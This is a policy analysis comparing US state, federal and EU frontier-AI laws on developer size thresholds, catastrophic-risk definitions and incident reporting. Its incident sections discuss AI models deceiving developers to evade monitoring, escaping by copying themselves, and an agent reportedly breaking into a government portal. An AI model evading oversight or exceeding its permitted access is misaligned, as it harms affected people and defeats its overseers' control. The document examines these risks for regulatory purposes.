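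Both approaches include affiliates, which prevents a company from splitting $600 million in revenue between two subsidiaries to stay below the states' threshold. The state laws define affiliates as companies that control one another "directly or indirectly", but the federal bill mentions only control through an intermediary. On a literal reading of the bill, a parent company that directly owns an AI laboratory is not its affiliate. If the laboratory had $30 million in revenue over 36 months and its parent had $10 billion, the laboratory would count as large under the state laws but might not under the federal bill. This looks like a drafting mistake, which a state would repeat if it copied the definition.

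The bill would also let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the size thresholds, but not lower them. The thresholds are meant to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude others, whereas California is concerned with developers' resources. A power only to raise the thresholds fits the bill's goal poorly, because advances in efficiency, which the official would have to consider, could allow developers with less money to build dangerous models. The thresholds would then need to fall, and only Congress could lower them.

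The EU AI Act avoids the problem by applying its main duties according to the model, regardless of the provider's revenue. The California committee quotes the criteria the Commission may consider when it designates a model. None concerns the provider's income, and the closest is the model's reach in the European market. A state that adopted this approach would have to drop its size test and apply its heaviest duties to small developers as well.

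### Four developers under the state and federal tests

Four hypothetical companies have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. All four are frontier developers under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, but their size categories vary.

| Developer | Revenue last year | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $300 million | $400 million | $3 billion | Not large | Large |
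| Conglomerate | $600 million | $1.8 billion | $400 million | Large | Not large |
| Giant | $50 billion | $130 billion | $60 billion | Large | Very large |
| Open-weight laboratory | $15 million | $40 million | $2 billion | Not large | Not large |

The start-up shows the main weakness of the states' test. A company that can spend $3 billion on AI in three years can afford to write and publish a safety framework, but the states exempt it because most of its money comes from investors rather than revenue. The exemption may be brief, because if the company's revenue doubles to $600 million this year, all three states will class it as a large developer in January.

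The conglomerate counts as large under the state laws because of its total revenue, even if it earns nothing from AI. It has spent too little on AI to count as large under the federal bill. Excluding it makes sense if the aim is to focus on the companies investing most in AI, but less sense if the aim is to regulate companies that can afford to comply, since one with $600 million in annual revenue probably can.

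Replacing the states' test with the federal one would therefore bring in the start-up and exempt the conglomerate. A legislature could cover both by classifying a developer as large if it met either test, but its definition would then differ from both the other states' and the federal bill's.

The open-weight laboratory gives its models away, so it has little revenue despite spending $2 billion. It falls outside the FRONTIER Act's large category only because its revenue is $10 million below the threshold. Among developers that spend at least $1 billion, the revenue condition only exempts those that sell very little. These might include laboratories that release open weights and companies that have not yet launched a product.

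Low sales are a weak reason to expect low risk, because once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot recall them or monitor how everyone uses them. Under the June draft, the laboratory would not even count as a frontier developer, because its revenue is below $50 million. Under the EU's rules, all four companies would have the heavier duties if they offered their models in Europe, unless they persuaded the Commission that the models posed no systemic risk.

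### Duties below the size threshold

Some summaries give the impression that companies below $500 million in revenue have no duties. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026), for example, explains who the Illinois law applies to by describing "large frontier developers". A start-up that relied on this description would miss several requirements. Gluck correctly notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports.

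All three states require a short report from the start-up and the open-weight laboratory. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers can put this information in the "model card" that companies often publish with a new model, so the extra work should be small.

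The duties to report incidents and avoid false statements also apply to smaller developers. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Illinois General Assembly delayed the framework requirement until 2028 but did not delay the basic transparency report.

California and Illinois also prohibit all frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Developers must tell these employees about their rights. Only large developers have to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

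The states' main civil penalties do not apply to smaller developers, but California's whistleblower rules let an employee sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation. A court can order the company to stop retaliating and to pay the employee's legal fees.

Large developers in New York and Illinois also each pay a proportional share of the cost of administering the laws, so the definition of "large" determines who funds the regulator. Including the start-up would spread the cost among more companies.

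California's vetoed SB 1047 took company size into account through its fines. According to the committee's analysis, fines for certain harms could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for repeat offences. For a model that cost $139 million to train, the maximum first fine would have been about $14 million. Such fines scale with the developer's spending without a revenue threshold, but they could still ruin a laboratory that has already spent its money.

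The FRONTIER Act would also require a transparency report and incident reports from every frontier developer. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, each higher category of developer keeps all the duties of those below it. The Act's rule on false statements is narrower than the states' rules, covering only knowingly inaccurate or misleading statements in the transparency report. That report must include risk assessments made under the developer's framework, but smaller developers do not need a framework, so many would have few assessments to include.

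The federal penalties, however, would apply to every frontier developer. They could reach $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. If the open-weight laboratory reported an incident ten days late, it could owe up to $10 million, a quarter of its revenue over the past three years. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of the developer's size.

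## What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers a company's duties cover once it meets the compute and revenue thresholds. A large developer's framework must address the risks inside the definition and can leave out the rest. New York and Illinois copied the wording that California's legislators chose in the summer of 2025, and the FRONTIER Act uses most of it, so that wording now matters well beyond California.

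### The California definition, clause by clause

The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack contains five requirements, and a risk must meet all of them.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the statute defines neither word. In ordinary legal use, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer could have anticipated it, and material if it is large enough to affect a decision. The statute sets no minimum probability. So if a company estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that its model will help someone kill 1,000 people, it could call that risk material because of the possible death toll or immaterial because of the low odds.

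The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model must also materially contribute to the harm. Because storage counts, a model stolen from the company's servers could pose a catastrophic risk even if no customer had ever used it. A material contribution need not be the main cause. If a model solved the one step that a terrorist group's trained chemist was stuck on, it would probably have contributed materially, even though the group did everything else.

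The harm must exceed either 50 deaths and serious injuries combined or $1 billion in property damage. For example, 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. Harm to people and harm to property are not added together, so an attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would not meet either threshold. Property can be tangible or intangible, so stolen cryptocurrency and destroyed data should count, as well as damaged factories. The statute does not define "serious injury", so it is unclear whether lasting psychological harm would count.

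All this harm must arise from "a single incident", another term the statute leaves undefined. The missing definition matters most for harm that builds up over time. If a model defrauded 600 companies of $2 million each over a year, the total would be $1.2 billion, but a court might count 600 incidents instead of one.

Finally, the incident must involve one of the three listed behaviours. The clause on expert-level help with weapons leaves out conventional explosives, so advice on bombing a stadium would not qualify.

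The clause on acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" covers only cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft. If a model running a refinery set it on fire and caused $1.5 billion in damage without hurting anyone, the crime would be arson, which is not listed. The fire would count only if it was also a cyberattack or the model had evaded control.

Evading the control of the developer or user is the remaining behaviour, and it does not require any crime.

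The requirement of no human oversight leaves a large gap. Suppose a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, and 200 people die. The attack falls outside the definition because the model did not act alone, did not help with any of the four kinds of weapon and obeyed its user throughout.

Short summaries often lose these details. Gluck's chart gives the casualty figure as "50+", which most people would read as 50 or more, while the statute requires at least 51. The chart also describes the autonomous conduct as anything that would be "a crime", without the statute's list of four crimes. Gluck adds that the definition includes "additional model behaviors", as though these widened the definition, when they narrow it. The synopsis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions more than 50 deaths but omits serious injuries. A legislator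 who wants to match California's definition should copy it from the statute, not from a summary.

### The exclusions

The definition has three exclusions. The first covers information that is already public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer is therefore not responsible for risks from information available in a library, but it cannot claim the exclusion on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

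The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. If the armed forces lawfully used a frontier model in an operation that killed 60 people, the developer's framework would not have to address it. The exclusion does not mention state police or foreign governments.

The definition also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This exclusion seems to add little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models are one component in a larger product.

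All three states also have a rule, outside the definition itself, that a fall in the value of equity (shares in a company) does not count as damage to or loss of property. The New York State Senate (2026) gave this rule its own section, and the Illinois General Assembly put it among the civil penalties. A legislature that copied only the list of definitions would miss the rule, and a fall in share prices might then count toward the $1 billion.

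The committee lists the exemptions for public information, federal activity and equity among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The exemption for public information also has a basis in the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what older technologies such as search engines already pose.

### Identical words in New York and Illinois

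Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The three texts differ only in numbering, punctuation and whether they spell out "fifty".

The same words could still come to mean different things in California and New York, because copying a definition does not copy the law around it. New York's new office can adopt rules to implement its law and might use them to explain what a single incident is, but California's courts would not have to follow that reading. The list of crimes also refers to offences that each state defines for itself. In California, an assault can be an attempt to injure someone, while New York's basic assault offence requires an actual injury. New York's penal law also calls the general offence of stealing "larceny" rather than "theft". These differences should rarely matter when the harm has to exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion.

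The three states also differ in how they might revise the definition. The yearly review by California's Department of Technology covers the definitions of models and developers, but not of catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, the yearly reports that begin in 2028 and 2029 can recommend changes to any part of the law.

### The FRONTIER Act's wording

The U.S. House of Representatives bill keeps both harm figures, the single-incident rule and the three exclusions. It mostly changes the description of what the model does.

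| Element | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same four, and cyber weapons | Wider |
| Kind of help | "Expert-level assistance" | Assistance "that is not publicly available" | Wider in some cases, narrower in others |
| Stage of the weapon | Creation or release | Development or release | Little or none |
| Autonomous conduct | No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | No meaningful human oversight or intervention | Little or none |
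| Fall in share value | Excluded in a separate clause | Excluded in the definition of property | None |

Adding cyber weapons would fill much of the gap in the state definition. If a model wrote new malware for the criminal who attacked the power grid, it would have helped to develop a cyber weapon, and the 200 deaths would count even though a human was in charge throughout. But the bill does not define "cyber weapon". Security researchers write code that exploits software flaws to test defences, and it is unclear when such code becomes a weapon.

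The change from expert-level help to help that is not publicly available is harder to assess. It widens the definition to include help that is secret but simple. For example, a model might reveal an unpublished weakness in how a laboratory stores a pathogen. The state laws might not cover this, because using the information might take no expertise, but the federal bill would.

The new phrase could also narrow the definition greatly, because the bill does not rule out counting help from another AI model as publicly available. If a free chatbot coached anyone who asked through producing a nerve agent, its developer could argue that the coaching was publicly available. The bill's exclusion for public information avoids this problem by referring to sources "other than a foundation model", as the state laws do, but the weapons clause lacks those words. Congress probably did not intend a model's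 public availability to be a defence. A state that adopted the federal wording should add the missing words to the weapons clause.

Unlike the state laws, the bill would also require the licensed organisations that assess very large developers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Assessors would therefore have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, not just decide whether the risk is material.

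The Under Secretary could raise the compute and size thresholds, but if Congress enacted the harm figures of 50 people and $1 billion, only Congress could change them.

### How the figures moved

California's SB 1047 used the term "critical harm" rather than "catastrophic risk". Critical harm included mass casualties (the bill gave no number) or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, as well as other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity. Later bills doubled the damage figure, set a number for casualties and dropped the open-ended category.

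| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Must the harm come from one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | No |
| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53, final text; amended RAISE Act; SB 315; FRONTIER Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |

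California's threshold of 50 in SB 53 is lower than New York's 100 in the first RAISE Act, so it covers more events. Gluck described California's threshold as higher when comparing the two laws.

The first version of the RAISE Act also had stricter rules on causation. Harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. Suppose a researcher used a model to make a toxin after getting around safeguards that had withstood every known attack. The developer could have argued that it had no reasonable way to prevent this. Under the present wording, the developer's activities need only have materially contributed to a foreseeable risk.

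Those tests made more sense in the original law, which prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, because a company facing a ban needs to know how far its responsibility extends. New York removed the tests along with the ban when it moved the law closer to California's text, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* summarises.

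The July 2025 version of SB 53, as the committee described it, covered models that helped with a cyberattack as well as those that carried one out alone. It required only "limited human intervention" for the listed crimes, and it included any serious or violent felony. The final text in September halved the casualty figure but narrowed all three elements.

The two versions therefore cover different events. Suppose a model carries out three attacks as part of one campaign, and each kills 40 people. Under the July text, the attacks would have counted together, because their combined 120 deaths exceed 100. Under the final text, each attack is probably a separate incident with fewer than 51 casualties, so none counts. A single attack that killed 60 people would not have counted under the July text but does under the final one.

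### Why 50 people and $1 billion

Legislators gave little explanation for these figures. In July 2025, when the threshold was 100 people, the committee wrote that the high threshold meant that "only the most dire situations are captured". This explains why the figures are large, but not why legislators chose these particular ones. In September, the committee discussed the definition and gave the new figure of 50 without explaining it. Its list of 13 changes that narrowed the bill does not include the lower casualty figure, which widened it.

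In its findings for *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature calls on developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but does not explain what scale is catastrophic. None of the ten findings in New York's amendment includes a figure. The lower casualty threshold may have been a concession in return for the narrower list of behaviours, but that is a guess.

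The committee gave a clearer rationale for the behaviours, arguing that each would once have required expert knowledge. It wrote that a search engine might point someone to facts about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can combine those facts and guide the user through making a new pathogen. This argument fits weapons and cyberattacks well, but theft and assault less well, since people have always committed those crimes without expertise. For theft, assault and evading control, the committee argued instead that a model can act with little or no human prompting.

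The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it weighs the costs and benefits of safety rules. At that rate, preventing 50 deaths is worth $650 million and preventing 100 is worth $1.3 billion, so the casualty threshold is roughly comparable to the $1 billion damage threshold. But 51 serious injuries with no deaths would also meet the casualty threshold, and most methods would value those at far less than $1 billion.

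Inflation will slowly reduce the real value of the damage threshold, because the definition does not adjust for it, but will not affect the casualty threshold. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in 2035 will be worth about $740 million in 2025 money.

The main reason to set the threshold at 50 people is that three states and the leading federal bill already use that number. No published analysis supports choosing 50 over, for example, 40 or 100.

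### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU AI Act instead defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market. That effect can come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, and it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

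Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers with persuasion or deception. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

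The first three of these risks overlap with the behaviours in the state laws. The Code defines cyber offence more broadly, to include helping human attackers. Manipulation has no counterpart in the state laws. The Code has no separate heading for the autonomous crimes listed in the state laws, although a model that stole money against its developer's wishes would come under loss of control.

A state that replaced its definition with the European one would cover many more harms. For example, a model that systematically helped employers discriminate against disabled applicants might affect millions of people without killing anyone or destroying property. It could pose a systemic risk to fundamental rights under the European definition, but could not count as a catastrophic risk under the state's.

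The European wording also requires more judgement. After an accident, a company can usually establish whether more than 50 people died or suffered serious injuries. Deciding when an effect on "society as a whole" becomes significant is much harder. In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can discuss such questions with developers. A state attorney general would have to answer them in a lawsuit, unless the legislature also set up a regulator or wrote a more detailed list.

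The term "systemic risks" can cause confusion. The committee used it in the sense of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by nearly 100 experts, for problems such as job losses, market concentration, environmental damage and copyright infringement. Biological weapons and cyberattacks were in a separate category, malicious use, but the EU calls them systemic risks. A state that borrowed the term would have to say which meaning it intended.

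### Five cases

The following cases test whether each definition covers the risk of a particular event. All involve a model above the relevant compute threshold.

| Case | State laws | FRONTIER Act | EU systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 deaths in each of two incidents | No | No | Yes, if the risk can spread at scale |
| $1.2 billion fall in share value | No | No | Probably not by itself |
| Autonomous theft of $1.1 billion | Yes | Yes | Probably |
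| 60 deaths from a pathogen made with openly published text | No | No | Only if the model made the work easier |
| AI-run campaign to manipulate an election | No | No | Yes |

In the first case, a model attacks a hospital network without human oversight, and 40 patients die. A month later it attacks another network, and 40 more die. Neither incident reaches the threshold of 51 casualties unless at least 11 other patients were also seriously injured in it. If both attacks had happened on the same night, a court might treat them as one incident with 80 deaths, which would meet the threshold.

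But the definition covers the risk of harm, not only harm that has happened. After the second attack, the developer could hardly argue that a toll above 50 was unforeseeable. Its framework would have to address such attacks, even though neither was legally a catastrophe.

In the second case, an autonomous cyberattack destroys $300 million of a listed company's equipment and data, and the company's shares then lose $1.2 billion in value. Only the $300 million counts under the state and federal definitions. Excluding the fall in share value makes sense because part of it reflects the destroyed equipment, so counting both would count some of the loss twice. Small changes in share price can also produce large dollar losses. A 0.12% fall erases $1.2 billion from a company worth $1 trillion. Shareholders would have had a better argument for counting their losses under SB 53's July text, which referred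 to damage to "rights in money or property" and did not exclude equity.

The autonomous theft is the only one of the five that all the American texts clearly cover. A theft on this scale is plausible, since hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The state laws would cover such a theft if a model planned and carried it out alone, but not if human thieves directed the model. The FRONTIER Act might still apply then if the model had helped to build a cyber weapon. The single-incident rule could also matter, because a model that took $1.1 million from each of 1,000 accounts over six months might have committed 1,000 separate thefts rather than one.

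In the fourth case, a model reproduces a published paper, someone follows it to make a pathogen, and 60 people die. The death toll meets the threshold, but the exclusion for public information applies. The EU Act has no such exclusion, but a developer could still argue that the risk from repeating a published text is not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities.

The answer could change if the model did more than repeat the paper. The committee describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students explored how chatbots could help people without scientific training. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and supplied detailed protocols. Much of that information was probably already public, but scattered across many sources. The main dispute in a real case would probably be whether a model's collected and organised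 version is "substantially similar" to the originals. The committee's remark that a model can combine facts and guide a user suggests that it did not intend the exclusion to cover such a version.

The American and European definitions differ most clearly on the last case. A campaign in which AI agents pose as voters and spread false stories could change the result of an election without causing deaths or property damage, and manipulation is not one of the listed behaviours. The committee was aware of the problem, since its analysis discusses deepfakes that people had already used to try to influence elections. Many states regulate election deepfakes separately, but those statutes do not require a developer to assess whether its model could run such a campaign.

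The Code of Practice does require its signatories to make that assessment. A state that wanted the same result would have to add manipulation to the list of behaviours and find another measure of scale, such as the number of voters the campaign reached. Lowering its thresholds would not be enough, because even a threshold of one death would exclude the election campaign.

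## What counts as a reportable incident, and how soon

The definition of catastrophic risk mainly shapes what developers plan for. A separate definition, of a "critical safety incident", determines whether they must tell the authorities when something goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act and the three state laws use the same casualty and damage figures for catastrophic risk, but they would require developers to report quite different events.

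### Incidents with and without injury

The California Legislature wrote the four categories below, and New York and Illinois copied them. The U.S. House bill keeps all four but drops the requirement of death or injury from two.

| Event | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or altering or copying them | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always |
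| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Always | Always |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Only outside a test designed to provoke it, and if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Same as the states |

One minor injury meets the states' condition. If a model running warehouse machinery stopped obeying its operators and broke a worker's wrist, the developer would have to report it. If the same model kept running for a week despite shutdown commands without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the company in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk.

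The condition keeps trivial events out. Under the federal wording, an engineer who opened a weights file after their permission lapsed would cause a critical safety incident. The bill does not define "loss of control" either, so a developer might not know whether to report an agent that deleted the wrong folder.

For stolen weights, though, the state laws defeat much of the purpose of reporting by requiring a report only after somebody is hurt. California's findings describe incident reports as a way for the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge, and a report of a theft is most useful before anyone has used the stolen model. A legislature could drop the injury condition for copying weights and keep it for mere access, which would still avoid most of the trivial reports.

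New York's legislature originally took a position closer to the federal bill's. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 counted theft of weights and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested as safety incidents, even if nobody was injured, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's. Harmonisation therefore meant giving up some of the reports New York would have received under the original definition.

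The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The reporting schedule in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the copying of weights out of a developer's systems.

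### When each clock starts

| Regime | Deadline | Clock starts when the developer | Report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 72 hours | Determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
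| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; state attorneys general who opt in |
| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Section 15(c) of the act passed by the Illinois General Assembly sets a 72-hour deadline. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, also gives 72 hours, but CSIS gives 15 days. CSIS may have relied on an older draft, since the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, already had the 72-hour figure. The Skadden note gives New York's thresholds as they stood before that state's 2026 amendment.

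A reporting deadline's starting point can matter as much as its length. Suppose a security team sees signs of a break-in on Monday and confirms it on Friday. In Illinois, the 72 hours could start on Monday if the signs were strong enough. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on Friday and had 15 days from then to report it. The Future of Privacy Forum describes New York's "reasonable belief" test as stricter than California's for this reason.

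New York's wording is less clear than Illinois's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a report within 72 hours of a determination "or" within 72 hours of reasonable belief. A developer might argue that it can choose the later date. A court would probably reject that argument. Reasonable belief normally comes before a final determination, so the reasonable-belief test would almost never affect the deadline if developers could choose the later date.

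The Code sets its deadlines by type of harm:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations

The reporting period can begin when a developer only suspects that its model was involved in an incident. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a model that a developer reasonably suspects of having disrupted critical infrastructure. A developer has longer to report a death than a theft of model weights, possibly because it takes time to establish whether a model contributed to a death, whereas authorities can limit the damage from a theft only if they hear of it quickly.

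artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the Code is voluntary. A developer that has not signed must still report serious incidents under the Act "without undue delay", but the Code's fixed deadlines do not bind it.

Some comparisons use the wrong European rule. The law firm Freshfields finds California's 15-day deadline similar to the European 15-day limit for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. But developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55, as Latham & Watkins point out. The Code's deadlines relate to that duty and give developers five days to report stolen weights, so a developer that relied on the 15-day limit could report ten days late.

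### The 24-hour rule

When an incident imminently threatens death or serious injury, the states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule but names only law enforcement agencies.

The states' 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose a terrorist group steals a model's weights and announces an attack for the following week. The theft has not yet injured anyone, so it is not a critical safety incident under the state definition and the rule does not apply. Most companies would surely call the police anyway, but the statutes would not require them to. Under the federal definition, the theft would count immediately, and the company would have 24 hours to report it.

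The federal bill requires developers to report incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours "except as provided" in the paragraph on imminent risk, which mentions only law enforcement. On a literal reading, developers would have to report the most urgent incidents to law enforcement but not to the federal office that oversees frontier AI. Illinois imposes both duties without that exception, so a developer there must make both reports.

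### Stolen weights on a Monday morning

At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a hypothetical developer learns that intruders have copied the weights of its newest frontier model. Nobody is hurt. The developer operates in all three states, sells the model in Europe and has signed the Code. In this scenario, Congress has enacted the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the Act's reporting system is running and the state laws remain in force.

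| Regime | Report required? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | No | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Saturday 6 March |

None of the other state categories covers the theft. The weights might be worth more than $1 billion, and the statutes count intangible property, but the definition of catastrophic risk requires the model itself to do something dangerous, and here people stole it. If the model had deceived the company's monitoring to copy itself to an outside server, the states' deception category would probably apply, because the escape would be good evidence of a higher catastrophic risk.

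Two weeks later, at 9 a.m. on Monday 15 March, the developer learns that a criminal has used the stolen model to shut down equipment in a hospital, injuring a patient. The theft has now arguably "resulted in" bodily injury, although the developer could object that the criminal's decision caused the injury. If the theft counts, the developer must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday 18 March, and to California by 30 March. If other hospitals are in imminent danger, the developer must alert an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday 16 March.

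California might therefore receive its report 26 days after the federal government. Federal officials could have warned the state earlier, and California's attorney general could have opted in under the bill to receive the first report. Without a federal law, California would have to rely on a voluntary warning, a whistleblower or the news.

The contents of the reports would also differ. The state forms cover the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The Code's requirements include the chain of events, the people affected, corrective actions and a root-cause analysis, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit. Signatories must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It is unclear when a theft of weights would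 count as resolved, since nobody can be sure of having deleted every copy.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government website with data on the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

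*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) describes Australian officials' anger that OpenAI took months to disclose the breach. The government heard of it only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident itself "completely unacceptable", according to a November report in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The government may have been responsible for some of the delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on officials' emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

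California's law was in force in June, but New York's and Illinois's were not. The table applies each definition as if it had been in force and assumes the agent's model was above the compute threshold.

| Category | State laws | FRONTIER Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model's weights | No | No | No |
| Catastrophic harm | No | No | Not required |
| Loss of control | No, without an injury | Probably, if nobody told the agent to break in | No separate category |
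| Deceiving the developer | Too little known | Too little known | No separate category |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No such category | No such category | Possibly |

The state definitions probably do not cover the breach. The agent entered someone else's system, not the one storing OpenAI's model weights, and the breach's minor direct effects fall far short of 51 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Hacking an outside website also does not show that the agent deceived OpenAI. If the agent had hidden its actions from OpenAI's monitoring, the deception category might apply, but only if this also demonstrated materially higher catastrophic risk.

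The FRONTIER Act could cover the breach as a loss of control, since it requires no injury. An agent that broke into a government portal against its developer's wishes would fit the ordinary meaning of "loss of control". The case would be weaker if a person had directed the break-in, or if OpenAI could have stopped the agent at any time but failed to notice. Too few facts are public to settle this.

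Under the Code, OpenAI would have had five days to report the intrusion if it was a serious cybersecurity breach. Access to non-public government files suggests that it was, but the prime minister's description of the effects points the other way. The AI Act also generally exempts research and testing on a model before its release in Europe, so whether the duty applied depends on which model the agent was using and why. Even if it did apply, the Commission could not yet have enforced it, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

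A report to California would not necessarily have helped Australia. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the statute does not mention foreign governments or the owner of the hacked system. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include foreign ones. None of the American texts requires the developer to notify the victim. A state that wanted to prevent another such delay would have to require that notice as well as widen its definition.

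### Whether the counts can be compared

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The public will see only anonymised, aggregated information in yearly reports, which begin in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar report to Congress and the president by January 2028.

Suppose that developers suffer ten thefts of model weights in 2027, two of which injure someone, and report every incident as required. Each state would count the two that caused injury, and the federal government would count all ten. Adding the three states' figures would give six, although all three states had counted the same two thefts. Because the reports are anonymous, a reader could not tell which incidents appeared more than once.

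The states' incident totals may differ even though their definitions match. Illinois's first report will cover two years of incidents, while New York's will cover one. New York's law applies only to models with some connection to the state. California and Illinois, unlike New York, encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold, so their totals could include some voluntary reports.

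Members of the public can also report incidents in all three states. Each state must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's, and its yearly figures cover the incidents it has reviewed. An agency with more staff could therefore publish a higher count because it reviewed more of the public's reports. New York and Illinois could also receive some early reports under the "reasonable belief" test that turn out to be mistaken. Developers may amend a report, but the statutes do not specify whether an agency should then remove the incident from its count.

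Companies' willingness to report will also affect the figures. In its guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. None of the states' reporting sections gives a similar assurance, although keeping reports confidential should encourage companies to report.

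Using the same definition would solve only part of this problem, and switching definitions would create another. If California adopted the federal wording in 2028, its count could rise from two to ten with no change in the number of thefts. The state could keep its counts comparable over time by publishing a separate figure for each category and recording whether anyone was injured. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary require additional information in reports, so federal officials could also record injuries and publish a subtotal that matched the states' definition.

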